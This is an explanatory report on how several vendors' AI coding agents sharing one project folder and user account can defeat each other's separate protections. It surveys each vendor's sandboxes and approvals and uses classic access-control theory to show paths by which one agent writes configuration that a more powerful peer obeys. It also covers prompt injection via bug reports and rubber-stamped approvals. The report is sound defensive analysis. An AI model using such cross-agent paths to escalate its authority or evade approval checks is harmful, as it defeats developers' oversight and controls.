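# Why protecting each AI tool separately fails when several tools share one environment

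## What does it mean for several AI tools to share one environment?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a task. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey of software developers, defines it similarly, as a tool that can "read and modify a codebase across multiple steps on its own". Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot in its agent mode, and the agent in the code editor Cursor.

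A developer can install several of these agents on one computer and point them all at the same project. The agents then work among files, local services and credentials that they can all reach. Together with the user account the agents run under, these make up their shared environment, and the agents in it are peers. Each vendor protects its own agent, but whether those protections together protect the environment depends on how the agents work and what they share.

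### The loop inside an agent

An agent combines a language model, which only turns text into more text, with fairly ordinary software. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) illustrates that software with Ark, a small research agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, Ark joins its standing instructions, the user's task and a record of its previous steps into one text and sends it to the model. The model replies with the name of one tool and an input for it. Ark's tools can list the files in a folder, read a file, search for a phrase or run the project's tests. Ark runs the chosen tool on the local machine, adds the output to the record and repeats the loop. It stops when the model returns a finished change or after a fixed number of passes. Commercial agents have more tools, usually including one that runs any command a person could type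 into a terminal.

The model can act on a computer only through the program that runs its tools, so the agent has the same limits as that program. The model also receives the user's request, the contents of a source file and the output of a test mixed together as text in one context.

By default, there are few limits on what an agent can do. Operating systems grant rights to user accounts, and when a person starts a program, it normally gets the rights of that person's account, whatever its task. Security engineers call this ambient authority. Agents have it too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unsanctioned agents on company computers, describes them as running on laptops "with the developer's privileges". Ambient authority is convenient because an agent repairing a failing build may need the compiler, the package manager, the test database and the code-hosting site, and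 the developer's account already has access to all of them.

### Two agents and an editor

Suppose a developer maintains a small web shop. The code is in one folder, the workspace, which AI agents may read and change. The developer opens the folder in an editor, starts an agent in a terminal window and asks it to add discount codes. This agent, the writer, reads the project's instruction file, changes the checkout code, starts a copy of the shop on the local machine and runs the tests until they pass. The developer then opens a second terminal in the same folder and starts another vendor's agent, the reviewer, to look for mistakes. The reviewer runs Git, the version-control program that records the project's history, to see what changed. It runs the tests again and finds that two discounts together can push a price below zero. Meanwhile, the editor reloads files as they change on disk, formats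 them when the developer saves, and follows settings it loaded from the project.

The editor may well contain an agent too. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists four that the company has built into its editors' chat panel (Claude Agent, Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode), and dozens more can connect through a common protocol.

Real set-ups look like this one or are busier. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal for a safer system for running agents, describes developers who run three vendors' agents in parallel, one for architecture, one for server code and one for tests. In *How I Work With Agents Right Now*, Richard (2026) answers the question of which agent to use with "several, and it changes", and describes skills that the agents on one machine share.

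The writer, the reviewer and the editor have these things in common:

- The project folder. An edit by one program is what the others read next. Zhao describes the everyday accident, in which agents that work at the same time overwrite each other's changes.
- The user account. Unless someone has set further limits, the operating system gives all three programs the same rights.
- Version-control data. Git normally keeps the project's history, its branches and some settings of its own inside the folder, and both agents run Git commands there.
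- Local services. The test database and the running copy of the shop accept connections from any of the three.
- Credentials. Keys for servers, cloud accounts and the code-hosting site commonly sit in the developer's home folder, or in variables that the terminal passes to every program it starts.
- Instruction files, in many projects.

Separate copies of the folder stop the agents from overwriting each other's code, but *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the agents can still connect to the same database and reach the same credentials.

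Instruction files belong in that list because agents from different vendors can receive the same instructions. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, for two files: AGENTS.md, an open format that several vendors' agents read, and CLAUDE.md, which began as Claude Code's own. At least one of them was present in 26.3% of the projects. Both were present in 2,388, and in 1,722 of those, one file just pointed to the other. Almost every instruction addressed an unnamed agent, and only 8.6% of projects with such files named a particular agent anywhere.

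Agents also help write these files. In 36.4% of the instruction sets, Zarzycki found at least one later edit that carried an AI tool's mark. Some tools leave no mark, so this figure misses some AI-assisted edits, and the marks don't show which lines the agent wrote. Still, the web shop's instruction file could easily contain a line that the writer added last week and the reviewer follows today.

### Configuration, and why it sits in the project

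An instruction file is one kind of configuration. Configuration files are files that a program loads to decide what it may do, what it starts or which instructions it follows. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight configuration mechanisms in the documentation of five agents. Four kinds are enough for this report.

| Kind | What it determines | Example in the web shop |
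|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which actions the agent may take, and which need consent | The writer may run the tests freely but must ask before it installs anything |
| Instructions | Text that the agent program gives to the model: project notes, rules, reusable know-how | "Store prices in whole cents" |
| Tool servers | Separate programs or services that give the agent extra tools, usually through a standard named the Model Context Protocol | A server that lets the reviewer query the test database |
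| Hooks | Commands that the agent program runs at set moments | A formatter that runs after every edit |

Unlike hooks, permissions and tool servers, instructions work through the model, which may misinterpret or fail to follow them. The agent program runs a hook's command when its triggering event occurs, without depending on the model to interpret it. Permissions and tool servers also take effect in ordinary software, before or alongside anything the model does.

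Much of this configuration is in the project folder. Galster and colleagues note that developers can put such files under version control, where a team can inspect and maintain them together. A new colleague who downloads the web shop gets the same test command, tool server and formatter without any setup. If someone loosens a permission, the change appears in the project's history next to the changes to the code, and a reviewer can object to it. Developers keep personal settings in their home folders instead, and Galster and colleagues found that GitHub handled Copilot's general settings and tool servers through its website. Some configuration also works across vendors, since Copilot can read the instruction files of Claude Code and Google's Gemini agent as well as its own.

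This convenience creates a risk, because the workspace is the one place where an agent has standing permission to write, and agents and editors also read part of their configuration from it. The code that the writer should change is in the same folder, under the same account, as the files that shape what the reviewer does next. Vendors know this and protect some of those files.

### Prompt injection, sandbox and approval

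Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that steers an agent against its user's wishes. Suppose a stranger files a bug report about the web shop and includes a paragraph asking AI tools to do something the developer never wanted. When the writer opens the report to fix the bug, the stranger's paragraph enters the same context as the developer's request, and the model may act on both. Zhao lists project files, the notes attached to past changes, issue trackers and web pages among the places where such text can hide. Agents read these as a normal part of their work, so a developer cannot avoid the problem just by being careful.

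A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on what a program can read, write or contact. If the writer's sandbox confines writing to the project folder, the writer can change the checkout code but not the developer's tax records. The operating system enforces this limit independently of the model, so it holds even if an injection has steered the model. The sandbox must still allow writing inside the folder for the agent to be useful. Zhao points out that Claude Code and Codex, running in their own sandboxes, still change the live project folder in place. In the web shop, the reviewer and the editor have that same folder open.

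Approval is a person's or a reviewing model's consent to one proposed action. For example, the writer shows the developer a command to install a package and waits for the developer to read it and agree. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% of respondents block agents from making system changes without consent. The value of an approval depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the action. In Zhao's benchmark runs, confirmation prompts interrupted 45% to 57% of all tool calls, and Zhao argues that people who face that many prompts learn to say yes without reading. Zhao built Aegis OS to remove most such prompts and so has an interest in a high count, but security researchers have long worried about this habit.

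### How common is it to use several agents together?

Nobody seems to have properly counted the developers who run different vendors' agents in one workspace under one account. The 2026 surveys and studies below measure only something close to that number.

JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, and 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly. The company doesn't report how many used two, but its numbers imply a minimum. Around 39% used Claude Code at work, while 31% named it as the AI coding tool they used most, so roughly 8% used Claude Code alongside another tool that they used more. This leaves out everyone who mainly used Claude Code but also had a second tool. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey for shares of 66% for Claude Code and 59% for GitHub Copilot among coding agents. If the two percentages have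 the same base, at least a quarter of that group named both.

The number of tools per person also seems to be growing. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same 95 developers twice, and the average number of AI coding tools per developer rose from 1.9 to 2.9. The sample is small, and not every AI coding tool is an agent. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers a period when Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code (for part of the staff) and Copilot's command-line version. Copilot had already been in their editors for years. The engineers who had used it most in the editor had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot's command-line version than those who had not used it there at all. For many of them, the new agent was an addition, though from the same vendor.

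Project files give a lower figure. Of 2,853 GitHub projects in which Galster and colleagues found configuration for AI coding tools, 345, or 12%, had it for two or more tools, most often Claude Code and Copilot. This figure could be too high, because two colleagues with one agent each would leave the same trace as one developer with two, or too low, because a developer can run a second agent without leaving any trace in the project.

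Some code is already written by one AI product and reviewed by another. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 45,269 such cases among pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before a project accepts them. The quarterly count rose from 57 in early 2025 to 25,492 by the third quarter, but the total is only about 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests the study identified. These reviews took place on GitHub, so they do not show two agents working on one developer's machine.

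Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, the basis for *Agents on a leash*, asked the most direct question, but it was about coordinating agents, so the results don't show how rare sharing is. 69% of respondents said they use a single agent in their current workflows, 17% several specialised ones and 16% several that overlap or coordinate. A developer who works with one agent on Monday and another on Tuesday could fairly answer "single agent". Yet whatever Monday's agent wrote is still in the folder when Tuesday's agent starts.

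## Whose files do today's tools protect?

A vendor can guard configuration when an agent is about to write a file or when a program is about to load one. A writer-side check stops an agent from writing a sensitive file. In the web shop, the writer's program might refuse to change the editor's settings, or ask the developer first. A reader-side check stops a program from accepting settings from a location that others could have written to. For example, the reviewer's program might take a test command from the project folder but ignore a line there that loosens the reviewer's permissions.

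A writer-side check restrains only the agent that contains it. A reader-side check works no matter who wrote the file, but it protects only the program that contains it. Vendors use both and often revise the rules, sometimes within weeks, so any description of them needs a date.

### Rules that the agent program enforces

Claude Code has a longer list of protected files than Codex, Copilot or Cursor. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls them protected paths. In the version of 24 November 2026, Anthropic includes:

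- Git's data and settings, and the settings of tools that run checks when someone records a change
- the settings folders of VS Code and of JetBrains' editors
- settings of several package managers and build tools
- scripts that a command-line shell runs as it starts
- definitions of development containers, which are ready-made environments for working on a project
- Claude Code's own settings, plugins and lists of tool servers

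Claude Code's permission mode determines what it may do without asking, including whether it can write to a protected path. In Manual mode, and in a mode that accepts ordinary edits automatically, it asks the developer before such a write. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the write in the developer's place. A mode for unattended runs, which allows only pre-approved actions, refuses the write. Another mode skips permission prompts and allows the write, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. Developers can also write rules that approve certain actions in advance, but these rules don't pre-approve writes to protected paths because Claude Code checks for those paths first.

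The program applies all this, not the model that does the coding, so Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt or a project file don't change what Claude Code allows. But the program leaves many decisions to the developer or the classifier. In September 2026, auto mode was the starting mode on three of Anthropic's plans. By late November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. So in an ordinary new session, the classifier model now usually decides whether Claude Code may edit its own settings.

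It's hard to tell whether this makes the protection stricter or looser. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety. It tries to shield the classifier from prompt injection by removing tool results when Claude Code itself sends a request for review, so hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the classifier directly. People are not very strict reviewers either. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of manual prompts, but most of those may have been for harmless actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often someone approved a write they should have refused.

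With Copilot in VS Code, users can adjust the list. GitHub (2025) announced in September that Copilot's agent mode would ask for confirmation before changing certain files, which users can specify with file-name patterns. The example in Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, in its version of 22 November 2026, covers VS Code's own settings files and files of environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Whether Copilot asks also depends on the session's permission level. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, dated 18 November, describes a default level at which the developer confirms actions that no rule has already approved. At another level, a model reviews each tool call and refers those it does not approve to the developer. At the most permissive level, tool calls run without approval.

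Microsoft says its rule on sensitive edits covers supported editing tools, but not every write made through a terminal command. Claude Code has the same difficulty, which guidance from the University of Vermont helps to explain. An agent can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through a shell command. The built-in tools run inside the agent program, so the program can identify which file is about to change. A shell command starts a separate process, which may start others. The program can inspect the command before it runs, but after that it needs the operating system to limit what those processes do.

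### Rules that the operating system enforces

Codex uses the operating system's sandboxing tools by default, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (version of 26 May 2026) describes a default sandbox in which Codex can write to the workspace and to temporary folders. Three folders in the workspace stay read-only, along with their contents: `.git`, which holds the version-control data; `.codex`, which holds the project's Codex settings; and `.agents`, a name that belongs to no single vendor.

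OpenAI's *Sandbox*, from the same date, adds that the limits also apply to the commands that Codex starts, including Git, package managers and test runners. Suppose the web shop's reviewer is Codex, and one of the tests it runs tries to change something in `.git`. The operating system blocks the change, even if Codex never read that test's code.

This protection can interrupt ordinary work. Recording a change in the project's history means writing to `.git`, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* notes that Codex may therefore need approval to do it outside the sandbox. The developer gives approval by default but can have a model review the requests instead. This review covers only actions that already need approval, and if it fails or takes too long, the action does not run. The protection also depends on the sandbox mode. In a stricter mode, Codex can read files but needs approval to edit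 them, while a full-access mode removes the sandbox.

Developers can also write their own limits for Codex using permission profiles, which were in beta as of 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions*, in its version of that date, describes a profile as a named set of rules about files and network destinations. For each path, a profile can allow reading only, allow reading and writing, or deny both. A rule for a specific path overrides one for a broader path. If two rules name the same path, denial overrides write access, and write access overrides read-only access.

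OpenAI's example would suit the web shop. It makes the workspace writable, keeps the development container's definition read-only and denies access to environment variable files. A command that Codex runs could then edit the checkout code and read how the container is set up, but it couldn't open the file with the payment provider's key. Developers can also extend a built-in profile. A profile that extends the one for workspace editing inherits its read-only folders unless the developer explicitly changes them. If the operating system can't enforce a policy, Codex won't run the command.

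Profiles let a developer protect the configuration of any program, including another vendor's agent, but someone has to know which files matter and write the rules. Profiles also govern only the commands that Codex runs on the local machine. Tool servers and connections to other apps have separate controls. OpenAI advises particular care with some writes that a profile permits, because "later tools or users can execute those files outside the original sandbox context". Such a file is a handoff, in which one program writes the file and another, with different limits, later loads or runs it.

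Cursor combines a sandbox with approvals. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, in its version of 28 November 2026, lists paths that are always write-protected, whatever the user's or the project's sandbox settings. These include sensitive Cursor settings, VS Code's settings, parts of Git's configuration, and Claude Code settings files. For direct edits, Cursor lets its agent change workspace files freely but requires the user's approval for configuration files. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the program flags commands that need more access than the sandbox gives and asks before running them. A model can do part of the reviewing here too, through Auto-review, which Cursor's *LLM safety and controls* lists as the default run mode in recent versions. Cursor calls its run modes best-effort guardrails and does not present them as a hard security boundary.

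Claude Code and Copilot also have sandboxes for terminal commands. Anthropic describes one that restricts commands to particular folders, and stresses that file limits and network limits each depend on the other. Copilot's was still in preview on macOS and Linux in November, and experimental on Windows. When it is on, it limits terminal commands at every permission level, even if the developer has turned off the prompts. The code editor Zed, which has its own agent, does not let sandboxed commands write to Git's data, even if the user has given them permission to write everywhere else.

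### What a program refuses to load

All the rules so far stop an agent from writing. Claude Code also checks any starting permission mode requested in a project's settings file when it reads the file. It ignores a request for auto mode or for the mode that skips permission prompts, and in the latter case it starts the session in Manual mode. The developer can still choose either mode when starting the program or in the settings in the home folder.

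The location of the request matters because a project's settings may come from a stranger whose code the developer has just downloaded, or from any program that can write to the folder. Claude Code accepts those two choices only from places outside the project, so the check works whatever the source of the project's settings, even if no rule limited what the writer could change.

Codex has two checks of this sort. It first asks whether the developer trusts the project. If not, it ignores the project's settings, hooks and command rules, and loads only those of the user and the system. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, a trusted project's settings take precedence over the user's own. Even then, Codex ignores project settings that would redirect the developer's credentials, change how Codex logs in to its model provider, or make it run notification commands on the machine, and it shows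 a warning when it starts. A developer who wants any of these settings has to put them in the home folder.

Other vendors also ask users whether they trust a project. Mistral AI's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes trusted folders in Vibe Code, the French company's coding agent, which determine whether the agent may load a project's settings, skills and agent files. VS Code has Workspace Trust, with a Restricted Mode for unfamiliar projects. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes that tool servers configured in the project inherit that trust decision. A single decision can therefore cover a lot, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, in its version of 3 December 2026, advises developers to review a project's tasks, hooks and tool-server commands before trusting it.

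Folder trust works best as a defence against code from strangers. The owner of the web shop trusted that project long ago, and because that decision covers the whole folder, it doesn't by itself distinguish a setting the owner typed from one an agent added yesterday. The narrower refusals in Claude Code and Codex don't depend on that distinction, but each covers only the settings its vendor has singled out.

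### Settings that a project cannot override

Organisations can also use managed settings, which administrators set centrally for everyone's copy of a tool. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (version of 26 May 2026) describes two types. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session, while requirements are limits that users can't override. For example, an administrator might permit only the sandbox modes that restrict writing, or only tool servers on an approved list. If the user's settings, a profile or a command-line option conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user.

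Codex looks for requirements in three places: OpenAI's cloud service, Apple's system for managing company computers, and a file in a system folder. If two sources set the same field, Codex uses the value from the earlier one in that order, and later sources can only fill in fields that are still unset. OpenAI describes the cloud route as best-effort. On most computers, an ordinary account can't write to the system folder, so an agent that has only the developer's rights can't change the requirements there, and neither can its peers.

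OpenAI uses these controls on its own staff. In an 8 May account of how it runs Codex, OpenAI (2026) describes requirements that keep the agent inside the sandbox, a model that reviews requests to go beyond it, and a managed policy on network access. This is evidence that the controls are practical in a large company, but not of how often they have stopped anything.

Claude Code's managed settings let administrators turn off auto mode and the mode that skips prompts. Cursor has four layers of sandbox policy. In order of increasing priority, they are the user's file, the project's file, the team administrator's policy, and rules built into the product. A project can override some of the user's choices, but neither the user nor the project can weaken the top two layers. Cursor also combines the lists of blocked network destinations from all four layers, so any layer can block more destinations.

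Each of these systems manages one vendor's agent. The resulting problem is most visible in VS Code, where Copilot, Claude and Codex can all run, but Claude and Codex can't enforce the managed controls a company sets for Copilot. Microsoft disables both agents whenever those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception, and it warns that an exception doesn't make them enforce the same restrictions. A company that relies on Copilot's managed settings therefore gets consistent rules in the editor by giving up the other two agents there.

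### Whose files the lists cover

The table compares the groups of files that each vendor names in its writer-side rules.

| Agent and date of documentation | Vendor's own product | Other programs covered | Who enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 24 November 2026 | Claude's settings, plugins, tool servers and stored managed settings | Git, two families of editors, build tools, package managers, shells, development containers | The application, which in most modes asks a person or a reviewing model |
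| Codex, 26 May and 2 July 2026 | The `.codex` folder | Git, the vendor-neutral `.agents` folder, and whatever a developer adds in a profile | The operating system; a person or reviewing model decides on exceptions |
| Copilot in VS Code, 22 November 2026 | VS Code's settings, in Microsoft's example | Files of environment variables in the same example, and whatever the user adds | The application, which asks a person unless an approval or permission level already allows the edit |
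| Cursor, 28 November 2026 | Cursor's settings | Git, VS Code and Claude Code | The sandbox for commands; a person for direct edits to configuration |

In every row, the list includes the vendor's own product. Most of the lists also cover Git, which coding agents run all the time, and some cover editors and build tools. Everything that Anthropic added to Claude Code's list between 23 September and 24 November 2026 is also something that Claude Code itself loads: plugins, the stored copy of an organisation's managed settings, configuration files that the developer names when starting a session, and the real file behind a settings file that is only a link. In September, Anthropic said the list was meant to prevent accidental damage to the repository's state and to Claude's own configuration, although the list covered more than that.

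It is reasonable for a vendor to start with its own agent's files, because it knows which files the agent loads and what each can do, and it learns of changes before anyone else. Several vendors have also gone well beyond their own products. Anthropic protects the settings of editors and build tools that other companies and open-source projects maintain, as well as a project-level list of tool servers that VS Code can also load. Cursor protects settings files of Claude Code, a direct competitor. It also protects VS Code's settings, which partly protects Cursor itself, since Cursor grew out of VS Code's open-source code.

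But a vendor applies its list only to its own agent, however many programs the list covers. Zed says that its sandbox applies to Zed's agent and not to external agents that a user runs inside the editor. Microsoft advises people who use several agents in VS Code, "Don't assume that a setting for one harness protects another," where "harness" means the program around the model.

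## Why do separate protections not add up?

Suppose that every vendor's protections work exactly as documented, and that no agent can change its own configuration. In the web shop, the writer could still end up choosing the reviewer's settings. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Agents that share an environment have different powers. The reviewer might be able to query the test database, for example, while the writer can't.
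2. Each agent obeys some files. It loads permissions, hooks, tool servers or instructions from them, or it runs code that they contain.
3. A peer can write to at least some of those files.
4. A vendor's writer-side checks restrain only its own agent, and they cover that agent's configuration more fully than its peers' configuration.

If all four are true, an agent can bring about actions it isn't allowed to take by writing something that a more powerful peer obeys. No program has to malfunction for this to happen. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that security depends on how permissions combine across agents and people, not on how each agent behaves by itself. They are promoting their own security design, but the idea is much older than AI agents.

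The first premise matters because the argument is strongest where someone has confined one agent more tightly than another. If nobody has limited any of the agents, each already has all the rights of the developer's account, and the writer gains little by going through the reviewer, except perhaps a way around its own approval prompts.

### Lampson's access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes an access matrix, a table that records who may do what. It has a row for each domain, meaning a context in which a program has certain powers, and a column for each object that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object, such as read it or write to it.

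On an ordinary laptop, the operating system has one row of permissions for the developer's account, and the writer, reviewer and editor agents all share it. Sandboxes and vendors' rules split this row into several, one for each agent. But a different vendor fills in each row, and none is responsible for checking what the rows allow in combination.

Lampson noticed a related gap in his own rules. A domain could control a subordinate domain but couldn't stop it from cooperating with a third, independent one, for example to cheat on a test. To fix this, he suggested an additional kind of permission that the third domain would need before it could give the subordinate access to anything. AI vendors have no equivalent. Each can restrict its own agent but can't control what other vendors' agents write for that agent to read.

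The same paper describes an idealised system in which programs share nothing and communicate only through messages. The system labels every message with the sender's identity, which the sender can't forge, so the recipient can always identify the sender. A configuration file in a shared folder has no such label. The operating system can record which account owns the file, but the developer and all the agents use the same account, so when the reviewer loads a line from the file, it can't tell from the file's ownership whether the developer or the writer put it there.

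### From the matrix to a graph

The matrix shows what each agent can do directly. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), call this permission and distinguish it from authority, which also includes the effects a program can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file of account details and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read it without having permission.

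To find an agent's authority in a shared environment, draw a dot for each agent, and an arrow from A to B when A can write something that B obeys. An agent is reachable from A if a path of arrows leads to it, however many other agents are on the way. Then:

**A's worst-case authority = A's own powers ∪ the powers of every agent reachable from A**

The symbol ∪ means union, so this is everything that any of those agents can do. "Worst-case" means that each agent on the path carries out every instruction in the files it obeys.

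Configuration can include permissions. Someone who can write B's configuration may therefore be able to give B more permissions, which may let B write to more files. A careful analyst would draw B's outgoing arrows based on the most B could do under any configuration it would accept.

Miller and Shapiro explain that the arrangement of permissions alone can rule out trouble but can't confirm it. If the graph has no path from A to C and includes every way one agent can affect another, A can't make C do anything, whatever the models decide. If there is a path, trouble is possible but may be very unlikely. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), an experimental study of multi-agent systems, similarly concludes that the pattern of communication alone isn't enough to infer safety, because a message may arrive without the receiving agent proposing the action, and an agent may propose an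 action that the tools then refuse.

The calculation is easy. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, studied the corresponding problem for secrets, where one user copies a private file into a shared mailbox and another reads it there. They proved exactly which paths allow such a transfer under their rules, and showed that a computer can test for one in time proportional to the size of the graph. Two passive objects in a row, such as two files with no program to copy between them, block the path. For a handful of coding agents, a person could run the test on paper. Finding all the arrows in the graph is harder, because it requires knowing every file that each program takes instructions from.

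### An example with three agents

Take three agents with one power each. A can edit the project's code, B can connect to the internet, and C can publish the finished site. Each has one configuration file. Before any vendor adds protection, they can write to these files as follows:

| | A's configuration | B's configuration | C's configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | can write | can write | no access |
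| **B** | no access | can write | can write |
| **C** | no access | no access | can write |

Three of the graph's five arrows lead from an agent to itself. The other two lead from A to B and from B to C. A can't write to C's configuration, but it can influence B, which can write to it. A's worst-case authority therefore includes editing, connecting and publishing.

Now each vendor stops its own agent from writing to that agent's configuration. This clears the diagonal of the matrix and removes the three arrows from an agent to itself. The change helps because A can no longer directly loosen its own permissions. But those arrows never led to another agent, so A can still reach every agent it could before, including C through B.

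Removing either of the two remaining arrows breaks that path, with different results:

| | Own power | Worst-case authority after self-protection | If B can't write C's configuration | If A can't write B's configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Edit | Edit, connect, publish | Edit, connect | Edit |
| **B** | Connect | Connect, publish | Connect | Connect, publish |
| **C** | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |

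If publishing is the power that could do the most harm, keeping B away from C's configuration is the better choice because it protects C from both A and B. Keeping A away from B's configuration limits A to editing, but B can still influence C.

In an ordinary project folder, every agent may be able to write to all three files. Self-protection then leaves six arrows. A can influence C directly as well as through B, so removing one arrow no longer protects C. A may also get around its program's block on changing its own settings, because A can write B's settings and B can write A's.

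A single change at C's end still works. If C's program reads its configuration only from a place where neither A nor B can write, both arrows into C disappear. This reader-side check doesn't require anyone to know in advance which agents might be installed next to C.

However, C may also run code that A wrote, such as the script that builds the site. Writing code is A's job, so nobody can remove that arrow without making A useless. The danger depends on how much of C's power the code has while it runs.

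*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and warns against blaming every failure on the interaction between agents. It recommends testing whether an interaction matters by removing it and seeing whether the failure persists. The interaction matters in the example, because removing the arrow from B to C also removes A's power to publish. Researchers have publicly reported agents altering another agent's settings.

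### The confused deputy

The program that an arrow points to uses its own legitimate powers for someone else's purpose. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that any customer could run, and the customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own folder, so the company's engineers gave it permission to write there. The file with the customers' bills was in the same folder. A customer who had learned that file's name gave it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the folder, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

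Hardy saw three problems with having the compiler check the output file's name. The folder had not yet been named when programmers wrote that part of the compiler, the billing file was not the only sensitive file there, and some people could have had good reasons to send output to that folder. He traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. Some authority came from the customer who ran it and some from its own licence to write in the folder, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. The last time Hardy wrote down the system's rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

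The reviewer in the web shop is in a similar position. The developer gave it powers for reviewing code, and it takes directions from files that both the developer and the writer can edit. If the writer adds a line to one of those files, the reviewer may act on it, using its powers for something the developer didn't intend. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security risks in AI-assisted programming, uses Hardy's term for agents that can't reliably separate their developer's instructions from hostile ones in the material they read.

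### Biba's integrity levels

Eleven years before Hardy's article, Kenneth Biba had approached the problem from the other end, by asking what a trusted program can safely read. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives every program and every file an integrity level. A program's level depends on how trustworthy its user is, and should be no higher than its task requires. A file's level depends on how much harm an improper change could cause. The strict version of the policy has three rules:

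- A program may read only files at its own level or higher.
- It may write only to files at its own level or lower.
- It may call on only those programs that are at its own level or lower.

Biba proved that under these rules, information can never move from one file to another with a higher level, however many programs handle it along the way. Each program can only read files at or above its own level and write files at or below that level, so no step can move information to a higher level.

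Biba compared a direct threat to an assault with a knife, and an indirect one to poison in somebody's food. A rule that keeps the writer away from the reviewer's settings guards against direct threats, and Biba's reading rule guards against indirect ones by stopping the reviewer from taking in anything from a level below its own.

Hardy and Biba each address a problem that the other leaves out. Suppose an agent with access to the shop's live price list copies new prices from a project file. It writes to the right file, using authority the developer gave it for that purpose, but if a peer put a wrong price in the project, customers will see it. Hardy's remedy, which makes a program state which authority it is using for each action, would not prevent this. Biba's rules would block the copying because the project file has a lower integrity level than the live list.

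In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk made this difference precise for a small programming language by proving that freedom from confused deputies is a strictly weaker guarantee than full integrity protection. Their definition of a confused deputy is broader than Hardy's story and includes cases like the price list. They also showed that capabilities, which Hardy favoured, stop an attacker from handing a deputy the wrong object, but not from influencing what the deputy writes to the right one.

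Biba's levels do not record purpose. The statistics file and the billing file could have had the same level, and the compiler could have had permission to write to both, so the levels would not distinguish the legitimate write from the mistaken one. Strict integrity could have protected the billing file only by stopping the compiler from reading low-level requests, including harmless ones. Similarly, if a company gives A, B and C the same level, A can influence C without breaking Biba's rules, even though only C is supposed to publish.

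Strict integrity is also hard to combine with programming, because a reviewer has to read code that it doesn't yet trust. MITRE's report considers two looser versions. The first restricts writing but lets programs read anything, and leaves them responsible for checking what they read. Today's writer-side checks resemble this version. In the second, a program that reads a low-level file drops to that file's level, so a writer that had just read a stranger's bug report would lose the right to change configuration. This fits prompt injection rather well, but Biba disliked how it worked in practice, because a program could lose access to files it needed and regain it only by restarting.

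### "The model will refuse"

A well-trained model might decline to put a harmful line in a peer's configuration, or to follow one it finds there. It is legitimate to take such behaviour into account. Miller and Shapiro note that anyone who knows how the programs on a path behave can set a tighter limit on authority than the graph does. But they had in mind simple programs that a person could analyse. Developers know how a language model tends to behave from training and testing, which is useful evidence but not the same kind of knowledge as analysing a simple program provides.

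Often the request also gives the model no reason to refuse. If the developer asks the writer to get the tests running, adding a command to a file that the reviewer also loads may look helpful. If that command is a hook, the reviewer's program runs it without passing it through the reviewer's model, so only the writer's model could have refused. When instructions do pass through both agents' models, the second check adds less protection if the agents use the same model. Yang and colleagues point out that such agents can behave in correlated ways.

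A model's refusals can make unsafe actions rarer, but ordinary software has to block them to rule them out. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of agents in which one model validated requests (*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*). With a separate authorisation check in place, the rate of unsafe actions was 0%, even though the validating model was still compromised.

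### "The user will see the change"

How much the user sees depends on the agent and its mode. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and identifies who had to take part in each. With Codex in the mode that asks the user for approval, 597 were possible. The user had to take part in 279 of them, and the agent could bring about the other 318 alone. In the mode with automatic review, a second model replaced the user for the same 279.

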